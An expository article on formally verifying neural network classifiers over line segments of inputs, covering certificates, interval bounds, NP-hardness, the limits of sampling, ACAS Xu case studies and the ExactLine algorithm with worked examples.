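# Certifying Neural Networks over Line Segments of Inputs

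## Classifiers, certificates and the sets of inputs they cover

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves mathematical statements about trained networks. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, and a typical proof shows that a classifier gives the same answer for every image in some infinite set. Usually the set is a small region around one photograph. Fewer papers study a line of images, such as all the blends between two photographs or all the views of an image as it rotates.

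People want such proofs because of adversarial examples, inputs that differ from an ordinary one by a change too small for a person to notice but receive a different label. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out. A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a network. The requirement that small changes to a picture should not change its label is much easier to state, so most verification work proves statements of that sort.

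### Classifiers, margins and ReLU layers

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns m scores, one per class. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072. The label is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin at x is

margin(x) = f_y(x) − (the largest f_i(x) over all other classes i).

The prediction is correct where the margin is positive. A margin of exactly zero is a tie. Authors treat ties differently, but the difference rarely matters.

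The function f is a chain of layers. A ReLU layer applies an affine map Ax + b to its input x, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector, and then replaces every negative coordinate with zero. This is written max(Ax + b, 0). The last layer of a classifier usually leaves out the max so that scores can be negative.

Bollig gives a ReLU network small enough to read, with two inputs, three neurons and one output:

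h1 = max(x1 − x2, 0), h2 = max(x2, 0), h3 = max(−x2, 0), output = h1 + h2 − h3.

Since h2 − h3 always equals x2, the output is max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2, which is the larger of x1 and x2.

The same example shows why ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its affine input. Once we fix which neurons are on, every layer is an affine map, and so is their composition. In Bollig's network, the lines x1 = x2 and x2 = 0 divide the plane into four regions. The output is x1 on the two regions where x1 > x2 and x2 on the other two.

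A network with k neurons has up to 2^k on/off patterns. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, has 300 neurons per network, so each network has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns. Most of these patterns match no input, but much of the work of verification is finding which ones do.

### What a certificate consists of

A certificate consists of a set S of inputs, a property of the network's output, and a proof that the property holds at every input in S. Most often, S is the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the property is that the margin stays positive. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, formulates the task as minimising over S each difference between the correct class's score and another class's score. The certificate holds if all these minima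 are positive, and a positive lower bound on each is enough to prove this.

A verifier is a program that takes the network, the set and the property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "true" only when the property holds, and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

Suppose a network with a single input x has margin |x| − 0.1, which two ReLU neurons can compute as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) − 0.1. The property to verify is that the margin is positive for all x between −1 and 1. A verifier that evaluates the network at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 finds margins of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 and returns "true". At x = 0 the margin is −0.1, so this verifier is unsound. It is still complete, since a property that holds everywhere also holds at the four points. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, make the same observation about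 any search for adversarial examples that returns "true" when it finds none. Conversely, a verifier that returns "unknown" to every question is sound but useless.

Both failures occur in real tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, refines the most promising ones and returns "true" if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers on a benchmark of image generators. Another, SuperSimple, proves properties only by computing bounds, and gives up when the bounds are too loose. It proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, while the leading tools proved 139.

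Soundness has a further limit. The proof concerns the function f over the real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which in double precision with downward rounding equals 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. They built networks with hidden behaviour that such details of the hardware or software trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks as deployed. Someone has to plant such behaviour, and in an ordinary network the discrepancy is usually a small rounding error that matters mainly when the margin is close to zero.

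### The sets

| Set | Formula | Dimension | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sample | {x₁, …, x_k} | 0 | Is the answer right at these k inputs? |
| Ball around x₀ | all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε | n | Can any change of size up to ε alter the answer? |
| Box | all x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each coordinate i | up to n | Does the answer hold for every combination of values within these ranges? |
| Segment from Q to R | all Q + α(R − Q) with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | 1 | Does the answer hold all the way from Q to R? |
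| Curve | all T(x₀, θ) with a ≤ θ ≤ b | 1 | Does the answer hold at every setting of a transformation T, such as a rotation by θ degrees? |

The shape of a ball depends on how one measures distance. Most of the verification literature uses the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the ball a box with sides of length 2ε.

Balls and segments differ in how far they let pixel values change, as well as in dimension. A ball with ε = 2/255, a common choice for colour photographs, lets each pixel value change independently by at most two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A segment between two photographs can change a pixel value by all 255 steps, but the single parameter α determines all the pixel values together. In general, neither set contains the other, so certifying one does not certify the other.

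A box can always enclose a curve of inputs, but it usually also contains inputs that are not on the curve. The MetaRoom benchmark in the competition starts from a one-parameter camera motion, either a shift of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. Its designers record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the motion and give verifiers the resulting box, which has 5,376 coordinates. A proof over that box covers the whole motion, but a counterexample is harder to interpret because it may combine pixel values that no single camera position produces.

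### Two meanings of "point-wise"

People use "point-wise verification" to mean two things. It can mean a point check, which is running the network on a chosen input and looking at the label. A finite set of point checks is a test and proves nothing about the inputs in between. The phrase can also mean a ball certificate, which is a proof about the infinitely many inputs in a ball centred on one test input.

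The usual accuracy figures reflect the difference between point checks and ball certificates. Ladner and colleagues list results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 10,000 test images. The network labels 83.54% of the images correctly, as measured by a point check on each image. For 66.04%, the verifier also produces a ball certificate, proving that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the label. The verifier ran out of time on at most 658 of the 1,750 images that were labeled correctly but not certified.

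When the verifier is sound but incomplete, the share of certified images is only a lower bound on the share that are truly robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loose bound can miss a robust image but can never certify one that is not robust. Successful attacks give an upper bound on the robust share. In the paper's example on handwritten digits, a single verifier certified 22% of the images and a cascade of two verifiers certified 36%, while the upper bound was 48%, so the true share lies between 36% and 48%. These figures concern only neighbourhoods of test images, so they do not establish how the network behaves along the path from one test image to another.

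### Interval bound propagation on two neurons

The cheapest way to prove something about a box is interval bound propagation, which pushes a lower and an upper bound for each number through the network, one layer at a time. Take the box with x1 between 1 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 2, and a layer of two neurons:

h1 = max(x1 − x2, 0), h2 = max(x1 + x2, 0).

Suppose the correct class has score h2 + 1.5 and the only other class has score h1. The margin is then h2 − h1 + 1.5.

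1. The smallest value of x1 − x2 combines the smallest x1 with the largest x2, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. The largest value is 3 − 0 = 3. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1 and 5.
2. The max cuts off negative values, so h1 lies between 0 and 3, and h2 between 1 and 5.
3. The margin is at least 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and at most 5 − 0 + 1.5 = 6.5.

The lower bound is negative, and the method returns "unknown". Yet the property is true. Where x1 is at least x2, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 1.5 = 2·x2 + 1.5, which is never below 1.5, and elsewhere in the box it is larger still. The trouble is in step 3. The bound pairs h2 = 1, which requires x1 = 1, with h1 = 3, which requires x1 = 3, and no input satisfies both. Interval bound propagation forgets that the two neurons share their inputs. It is sound, because the true range always lies inside the computed one, and it is incomplete. (Zonotopes and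 linear bounds, two more elaborate ways to enclose a layer's outputs, keep some of the forgotten dependence.)

One remedy is to cut the box in two. When x1 is between 1 and 2, h1 is at most 2 and h2 is at least 1. When x1 is between 2 and 3, h1 is at most 3 and h2 is at least 2. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, and the two halves cover the box, so these bounds certify the whole box. This method, called branch and bound, splits the problem, bounds each part with little computation, and splits again any part that remains undecided. Many verifiers split on whether a neuron is on or off instead of splitting the input.

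### Why exact answers are hard over boxes

One split was enough here, but in general the number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network. There is strong reason to think that no method avoids this in every case, because exact verification of ReLU networks over full-dimensional regions such as boxes is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in time polynomial in the size of the network would also make it possible to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, including many problems in logic and scheduling for which nobody has found a fast method.

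A logical formula can be encoded as a network with a single hidden layer. Each input, between 0 and 1, stands for a true-or-false variable. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" fails at exactly one setting of its variables, and the neuron max(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3, 0) equals 1 at that setting and 0 at the other seven. The network has one such neuron per clause, plus a few that detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Some input in the box then produces a particular output exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. With v variables the box has 2^v corners, any of which might be the one that makes the formula true. The competition checks verifiers on 100 networks that encode formulas in this general way, because the right answer is known from the formula.

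*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the original claim that reachability is NP-complete but finds flaws in the earlier proofs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is already hard with one layer and one output, under conditions that practical networks easily meet. It also traces the difficulty to the ReLU neurons, because once their correct on/off pattern is known, only a system of linear inequalities remains, which computers can solve quickly.

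*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to any input set that contains an open set, which has some thickness in every direction. The result again holds for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It covers every box with sides of positive length. It does not cover a segment in two or more dimensions, which has no thickness in some directions, and this leaves room for exact algorithms for segments.

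NP-hardness describes the worst case, so in practice nobody can guarantee a running time, and a verifier may finish one image in a second and never finish the next. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems on two image networks with a few million parameters, and all 18 on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters.

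The overall rate of about 94% doesn't predict the rate for a new network, because the people who propose the benchmarks choose the problems and the time limits, and some remove the easy cases beforehand. Results on six networks trained specifically to be easy to certify are a better guide to how much computation certification takes. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per image, left 2,994 of 60,000 ball problems (about 5%) undecided on these networks. On the worst of the six, it left 14.33% undecided.

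## Why checking isolated points is not enough

Many changes that a classifier encounters in use can be described by a single continuous variable, such as the thickness of fog, the amount of daylight, the tilt of a camera or the distance to another aircraft. As the variable changes, the corresponding inputs form a line segment or a curve. If the network should give the same answer throughout the change, a proof must cover every input on that segment or curve. The argument for certifying these sets is that such changes are common, checking isolated points leaves gaps, and real networks sometimes fail in those gaps.

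### Changes with a single setting

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, describe a brightness change as adding one number to every pixel value, and a contrast change as multiplying every pixel value by one number. Each pixel value changes at a constant rate as that number grows, so the image moves along a straight line. If x is the original image and the added number runs from a to b, the endpoints are Q = x + a and R = x + b. The point Q + α(R − Q) is the image with a + α(b − a) added to every pixel value.

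Uniform haze works the same way. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) models it by mixing each pixel with a fixed fog colour C, in proportions 1 − ε and ε. At ε = 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the fog colour remains.

| Change | Input at setting t | Path in input space |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x + t | segment |
| Contrast (gain) | t·x | segment |
| Uniform haze | (1 − t)·x + t·C | segment |
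| Blend of two photographs | (1 − t)·Q + t·R | segment |
| Distance reported by a sensor | one coordinate equals t, the rest stay fixed | segment |
| Rotation by t degrees | each pixel takes its value from a rotated position | curve |

Pixel values are limited to a range, say 0 to 1, and this puts bends in some of the paths. Paterson and colleagues use a different contrast formula, which replaces x with (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) and clips the result to that range. With g = 1/(1 − ε), the unclipped expression equals 0.5 + g(x − 0.5), so the image moves in a straight line as g grows. When a pixel value reaches 0 or 1, it stays there while the others keep moving, so the path bends. The whole path is a chain of line segments, which a verifier can check one at a time.

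Rotation is different because a segment, on which every coordinate changes at a constant rate from one end to the other, cannot reproduce it. When a picture of a bright dot rotates, a pixel in the dot's path first brightens and then darkens. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of a pixel value under rotation as nonlinear and in general not smooth, because it can have a kink where the rotated position crosses from one cell of the pixel grid into the next.

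A line segment in the network's input space may not correspond to a straight path through the air. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. If only the angle changes, the intruder moves along a circle in the air, but the network's input moves along a segment. If the intruder flies straight past, its distance and angle change together at varying rates, so the input traces a curve.

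A ball certificate at the original photograph does not replace a check along the path. For two small networks that read speed-limit signs, Paterson and colleagues computed the smallest per-pixel change and the lowest haze level that can cause an error. On one image, the first network tolerated a smaller per-pixel change than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.623 against 0.525). On another image, both networks had the same per-pixel limit of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 while the other failed at 0.225.

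### What a finite sample can miss

Suppose a network fails on a share p of a segment, and a tester runs it at k points chosen independently and uniformly at random. Each point misses the failures with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. For a failure interval that covers 0.1% of the segment and 1,000 checks, this is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a network misclassifies every input in an interval that covers 0.1% of a line segment. If a test checks 1,000 points chosen independently and uniformly at random from the segment, it has more than a one-in-three chance of missing the interval. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 checks, or about 30,000 if the interval is ten times narrower.

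Evenly spaced points do somewhat better than random ones. If neighbouring points are a distance h apart and include the endpoints, every failure interval of length h or more contains at least one of them. With 1,001 points, the tester is certain to find any failure interval that covers at least 0.1% of the segment. But a slightly narrower interval can lie between two points, and the tester does not know in advance how narrow the failures are. If a thousand random checks find no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.3% of the segment fails, but not that none of it does.

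If a network's label is right up to some level of haze and wrong from there on, a few checks can locate the threshold. Paterson and colleagues use this idea in the testing mode of their tool. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, runs the network at the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer turns from right to wrong, and stops when the interval is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine halvings. The network is right at the lower end of the final interval and wrong at the upper end, but it could also be wrong at some lower level that none of the nine runs tested.

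In the paper's experiment on 30 images of one speed sign, a complete verifier that covered every haze level gave the same threshold as the point checks each time. This is good evidence in favour of point checks, but the experiment tested only one kind of change and two small networks, and the paper does not claim that the result holds for other images.

Other changes are less regular. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, tested image classifiers at every whole-number brightness shift from −100 to 100. On average over ten photographs, between 22 and 43 of these roughly 200 shifts changed the label, depending on the classifier. A plot of the failing shifts for one classifier showed no obvious pattern, though for blurring they did find a threshold above which the errors continued. The exhaustive check found up to 64.8 times as many brightness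 failures as a search that follows the network's gradient, a common way to look for adversarial examples.

A correct answer on one image also implies little about slightly shifted copies of it. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that moving a randomly chosen image down by one pixel changes a convolutional network's output with a probability of up to 30%. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that the problem persists in DINOv2, a much newer network, whose probability for the correct label of a golf ball swings widely as the picture shifts slightly. The same paper tests a method that is perfectly consistent under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Its answers still change under realistic shifts, which bring new content into the frame.

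### A strong left turn among the weak ones

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) plotted an ACAS Xu network's advisories for a head-on encounter, varying only the distance to the intruder so that the inputs formed a line segment. They made one plot from a finite sample of distances. For the other, they split the segment into pieces on which the network is linear, which gives the advisory at every distance.

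In the sampled plot, one stretch of the segment is entirely "weak left". The exact plot has a region of "strong left" inside that stretch, which the sampled plot misses because none of the sampled distances fell in it. A second pair of plots, in which the intruder's angle varies and its distance stays fixed, shows the same kind of difference.

A finer sample would also have shown the region, but Sotoudeh and Thakur object that nobody knows beforehand which sampling density is fine enough. The finding may not be serious, since both advisories turn the aircraft left, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second, and an unexpected strong turn need not lead to a collision. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a more worrying pattern when they repeated the computation for many segments and drew the results in one diagram. When an intruder is behind and to the left, the network may advise a weak left turn, towards the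 intruder. The diagram still has gaps, because the computation is exact along each line but does not cover the inputs between lines.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, compared sampling with systematic search on whole flights. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the altitudes converged during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. Their systematic search, which works backwards from collision states, usually found a near-collision in less than a minute.

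The random encounters were also misleading about the conditions under which the system fails. With converging altitudes, no near-collision among the 150 million simulated encounters involved an own speed above 343 feet per second, but the search found one at 964. A very large random sample can therefore miss a whole range of failures in the same family of networks. These figures don't measure how common hidden failures are on segments, because the set of encounters has several dimensions.

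### Bounding how fast the margin changes

Checking isolated points can prove a property of the whole segment if we also know something about the network or its inputs, such as a limit on how fast the margin changes.

Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance along the segment (L is called a Lipschitz constant), and we run the network at points a distance h apart, including both endpoints. Every point of the segment is within h/2 of a sample, so its margin is at least that sample's margin minus Lh/2. If the margin at every sample is above Lh/2, the runs and L together certify that the margin is positive on the whole segment.

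With L = 4 and h = 0.1, the threshold is 4 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.2. If all eleven runs on a segment of length 1 give margins above 0.2, the prediction is correct everywhere on the segment.

Testing the margins of neighbouring samples together reduces the number of runs needed. If two neighbouring samples have margins m₁ and m₂, the margin between them cannot fall below (m₁ + m₂ − Lh)/2, the value at which the steepest possible descents from the two samples meet. The margin therefore stays positive between them if m₁ + m₂ is greater than Lh, which is 0.4 here. A sample with margin 0.15 is below the threshold of 0.2, but if both its neighbours have margin 0.3, the margin cannot drop below 0.025 on either side. If a pair fails the test, the verifier can add a run halfway between the two points and test both halves.

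L is hard to find because it has to be a proven limit on the slope. The steepest slope between neighbouring samples is not good enough, because if there is a narrow failure between two samples, the true slope there is steeper than the slope measured between them. For a ReLU network, a valid limit is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance (with a small extra factor for subtracting one score from another), but this is often far too high. With six layers that can each triple a distance, L is 3^6 = 729, and margins of 1 then require samples less than 0.003 apart. With twenty such layers, L is about 3.5 billion, even though the true slope along the segment might be only 4.

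The same reasoning is easier to use where the function is simpler than a network. Batten and colleagues need linear bounds on the pixel values of a rotated image. They fit the bounds to a sample of angles, so the bounds may fail at the angles in between. To correct this, they use a limit on the rate of change to bound the largest possible violation over the whole interval of angles, then shift the bounds to compensate.

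### When rotation produces finitely many images

Pei and colleagues instead use the fact that two slightly different rotation angles usually produce the same input image. Their tool, VeriVis, rotates an image by moving each pixel to its new position and rounding that position to the nearest pixel of the grid (nearest-neighbour resampling), and a tiny change of angle usually doesn't change any of the rounded positions.

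A picture of three by three pixels shows how this works. With the origin at the centre, the pixel in the middle of the right edge is at (1, 0), and a rotation by c degrees moves it to (cos c, sin c). Its second coordinate passes 0.5 at 30 degrees, after which the pixel rounds to (1, 1). Its first coordinate drops below 0.5 at 60 degrees, after which it rounds to (0, 1). The other edge pixels change at the same angles. The corner pixels are further from the centre and change at about 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. The image therefore changes at only four angles between 0 and 90 degrees and takes at most five different forms, so five runs of the network cover every angle in that range.

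Larger images have more such angles, but the number is still finite. For 224 by 224 pixels and rotations from −2 to 2 degrees, Pei and colleagues list at most 95,496. A contrast change with a gain between 0.5 and 2 has at most 32,512 relevant settings, whatever the size of the image, because two gains that change the 256 possible pixel values in the same way produce the same image. On a laptop, they ran VGG-19, a large image classifier, on every version of one photograph in about 5 seconds for brightness, just under 4 minutes for contrast and about 12 minutes for rotation.

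This enumeration is a proof. Unlike most verifiers, it needs no access to the weights, and the number of runs does not depend on the network. Pei and colleagues applied it to commercial image-recognition services. But the enumeration works only because of the rounding. Many programs compute a rotated pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest originals, and this average changes continuously with the angle. Batten and colleagues work with such continuous changes and note that nobody can check them exhaustively.

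### Rounding to 8 bits

A similar count applies to segments if the images that reach the network have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, as in most image formats. Let Q and R be two such images. As α goes from 0 to 1, pixel value i moves steadily from Qᵢ to Rᵢ. Its rounded value passes through the whole numbers between them in order, and so it changes exactly |Rᵢ − Qᵢ| times. The rounded image changes only when at least one of its pixel values does. The number of changes is therefore at most the sum of these differences, and with the starting image included, the segment produces at most

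1 + Σ|Rᵢ − Qᵢ|

distinct images. For an image with 3,072 values and an average difference of 50, this is 1 + 3,072 × 50 = 153,601.

The true number is lower because many changes happen at the same setting of α. All pixel values that move by d steps change at α = 1/(2d), 3/(2d) and so on up to (2d − 1)/(2d). Since d is at most 255, changes can happen at no more than 1 + 2 + … + 255 = 32,640 settings, for an image of any size. Covering the segment therefore takes one run at each of these settings and one in each gap, or at most 65,281 runs. Pei and colleagues measured 5.9 milliseconds per image for VGG-19 when it processed images in batches. At that speed, 65,281 runs take less than seven minutes.

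So for a single segment between two 8-bit images, trying everything is a realistic alternative to a certificate. It also avoids the floating-point discrepancies that Szász and colleagues exploited, as long as the tester runs the same program on the same hardware as the final user. It has limits, however:

- The rounded images are generally not on the segment. Each pixel value can be off by up to half a step. A proof over the exact segment does not automatically cover the rounded images, and a check of the rounded images does not cover the exact segment. Which of the two is needed depends on what the network will receive.
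- The rounding has to come after the change. When fog thickens in front of a camera, the camera rounds the result. Software that changes the brightness of an image after loading it may not, since, as Yuan and colleagues point out, modern neural-network programs usually convert pixel values to floating-point numbers between 0 and 1. Even then the count is finite. A 32-bit α has about 1.07 billion possible values between 0 and 1, but VGG-19 would need about 73 days to go through them.
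- The counts multiply when several settings vary at once. By Pei and colleagues' figures, brightness and contrast together give about 200 × 32,512, or 6.5 million, combinations.

If the inputs do not arrive rounded, a designer can add the rounding. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose giving the ACAS Xu networks a first layer that rounds the sensor readings to a fixed grid. The verifier then runs the network at every grid point, which is feasible because the networks have so few inputs. The designers trained the networks to imitate a table of advisories, and rounding the inputs amounts to looking up the nearest entry in such a table, a method that gave acceptable accuracy in simulations.

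Bak and Tran extended the idea from single advisories to whole flights. They rounded positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, and proved that an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second avoids every near-collision under their assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the rounded system, which they say can be safe even when the original is not, so anyone who relies on the proof has to install the rounding as well.

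### Does a tiny failure interval matter?

An error confined to a small interval of inputs sometimes doesn't matter much. ACAS Xu operates at distances up to 60,760 feet, and 0.1% of that is about 61 feet. In Bak and Tran's model, the network runs once a second and the highest closing speed is 2,400 feet per second. At that speed, two aircraft cross those 61 feet in a fortieth of a second, so the network runs inside the interval in about one encounter out of 40. If it then outputs a strong left turn instead of a weak one for one second, the aircraft turns 1.5 degrees too far.

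At a closing speed of 60 feet per second, though, the aircraft spend a full second in the interval, and the network runs during that second in practically every encounter. A wrong advisory can also affect later ones, because the previous advisory helps determine which of the 45 ACAS Xu networks runs next. And someone who wants the system to fail can aim for the interval, however narrow it is.

Rare failures can also be serious. In one encounter that Bak and Tran found, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back into that path. A common measure of quality compares the number of near-collisions in many simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on this measure and still cause such collisions.

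Some uses depend only on how much of the segment the network fails on. An exact analysis can compute the fraction of the segment on which the network is robust, and a user may decide to accept 99.9%. But robustness on 99.9% of the segment is a weaker claim than a certificate for the whole segment, and random checks only estimate the fraction.

### A segment has no volume

A segment has volume zero in a space with 3,072 dimensions, so an image drawn uniformly at random from a box will almost surely miss it. One could conclude that a proof about a segment covers only inputs that never occur.

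Real inputs are not drawn at random from a box. When only the fog changes, the ideal images all lie on one line, and the rest of the box is irrelevant. The objection that a line has no volume would also apply to test accuracy, which is measured on a finite set of points that has no volume either.

Camera noise, however, puts a photograph of a foggy sign near the segment rather than on it. A positive margin gives some protection against this. If the margin is at least m everywhere on the segment, and L limits its rate of change in every direction, then the prediction is also correct at every input closer than m/L to the segment. With m = 0.2 and L = 4, this gives a tube of radius 0.05, which, unlike the segment, has volume. Because a ReLU network is continuous and a segment includes its endpoints, every segment with a positive margin throughout lies in some tube of correct predictions. Without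 a proven L, the tube's radius is unknown and may be smaller than the noise.

### A blend of two photographs is not a natural image

The midpoint between a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car is a double exposure, which an ordinary photograph of either would not usually resemble. It has no obviously correct label, so requiring the label "dog" along the whole segment would make no sense. Even the midpoint between two photographs of dogs may show two faint heads, and an error there is weak evidence of how the network treats ordinary pictures of dogs.

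This is a good reason not to treat segments between arbitrary photographs as models of real change, but it does not apply to segments whose intermediate points have a physical meaning, such as changes in brightness or in a sensor reading. Haze can also be modelled as a segment, from the original photograph to a plain fog-coloured image, and the intermediate images are the ones of interest. As Paterson and colleagues acknowledge, this model is a simplification because it assumes that the haze is equally dense everywhere in the picture.

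The haze example also shows that the endpoint needs to be chosen carefully. At ε = 1 every sign is the same plain rectangle, and no classifier can label it correctly for all seven kinds of speed sign. Two of the networks in the study assign the plain rectangle to the 50 km/h class, so their accuracy on 50 km/h signs hardly drops as the haze thickens. This is not evidence that they can recognize such signs through fog. A sensible certificate covers only haze levels at which a person could still read the sign.

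A straight blend of pixels does not correctly show changes that have no simple formula, such as a dog standing up. One alternative is to draw the segment in the latent space of a generative model and decode its points into images. The intermediate images may look natural, but they may not show the intended change. Yuan and colleagues point out that interpolating between two views of a face in this way can also change the person's apparent gender.

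## Exact verification along a segment

A usable limit on how fast the margin changes is hard to find, but ReLU networks allow another way to certify a whole segment. The segment divides into finitely many pieces on which the network is affine, so the outputs at the two ends of a piece determine every output in between. A program that finds the ends of the pieces only has to run the network at those points. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm finds them, and it produced the exact ACAS Xu plots that revealed the hidden strong left turns.

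### Finding the breakpoints

ExactLine takes a network f and the two ends Q and R of a segment. It returns a list of points P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ in order along the segment, with P₁ = Q and Pₙ = R, such that f is affine between each point and the next. The points strictly between Q and R are breakpoints. The list doesn't need to include the affine maps, because affine maps preserve ratios along a line. For example, at the point three tenths of the way from P₁ to P₂, the output is three tenths of the way from f(P₁) to f(P₂).

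The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time.

**Affine layers.** An affine layer adds no breakpoints, because it maps a straight segment to a straight segment or a single point. Convolutions are affine, and so is batch normalisation (a rescaling step) after training.

**ReLU layers.** A ReLU layer keeps positive coordinates and replaces negative ones with zero, so its behaviour changes only where a coordinate changes sign. If the segment that enters the layer runs from Q to R, its i-th coordinate is Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), which is zero at

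α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

The program computes this ratio for every coordinate, discards those outside [0, 1], and sorts the rest. Between two neighbouring ratios, every coordinate keeps its sign, so the layer is affine there. A coordinate with Rᵢ = Qᵢ never changes sign, so it adds no breakpoint.

**Several layers.** After a ReLU layer, the path is usually bent, but each piece is still straight. The program treats each piece as a separate segment, finds the breakpoints that the next layer adds, and converts them back to positions on the original segment. The conversion is easy because it preserves ratios. If the next layer bends a piece a quarter of the way along, the new breakpoint is a quarter of the way along the corresponding part of the original segment. If a piece has shrunk to a single point, later layers cannot bend it.

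Many image classifiers also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image. The program follows the segment until another value in the window exceeds the current largest, puts a breakpoint there, and continues. Sotoudeh and Thakur also give a version for any layer that is affine on each of finitely many regions with flat sides.

### Why the ends of the pieces are enough

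Let y be the correct class. On each piece, every score is an affine function of the position α, and so is the difference f_y − f_i for each other class i. An affine function on an interval reaches its minimum at an endpoint. The margin is the smallest of these differences, so it also reaches its minimum over the piece at an endpoint.

So the lowest margin on the segment is the lowest margin among P₁, …, Pₙ. If it is positive, the prediction is correct at every point of the segment; otherwise, the point with the lowest margin is a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

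The margin may still have a kink inside a piece, where the highest-scoring wrong class changes. Such a kink can only bend the margin downwards, like the ridge of a roof, so the margin's minimum over the piece is still reached at one of the piece's ends.

To find where the label changes within a piece, the program sets the difference of two scores to zero and solves for α. It then adds up the lengths of the stretches with a positive margin to get the robust fraction.

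### A loan network with two inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the algorithm with a network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

score = max(−1.7·age + income + 3, 0)

premium = max(2·age − 1.3·income + 3, 0)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at age 30, with the same raise every year. The segment runs from Q = (20, 30) to R = (30, 50).

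1. The affine part of the layer gives (−1, 4) at Q and (2, −2) at R.
2. The first coordinate rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at α = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at α = −4/(−2 − 4) = 2/3.
3. The segment therefore has three linear pieces, and the network has to run at four points.

| α | Age | Income | Score | Premium | Score − premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
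| 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

We can treat the two outputs as class scores, although they are not, and ask where the score exceeds the premium. On the first piece, the score is lower throughout. On the last piece, it exceeds the premium by 1 at one end and by 2 at the other, so it is higher throughout. On the middle piece, the score is 3α − 1 and the premium is 4 − 6α. They are equal at α = 5/9, when the person is about 25 and a half and earns about $41,100. The property holds beyond that point, so the robust fraction is 4/9.

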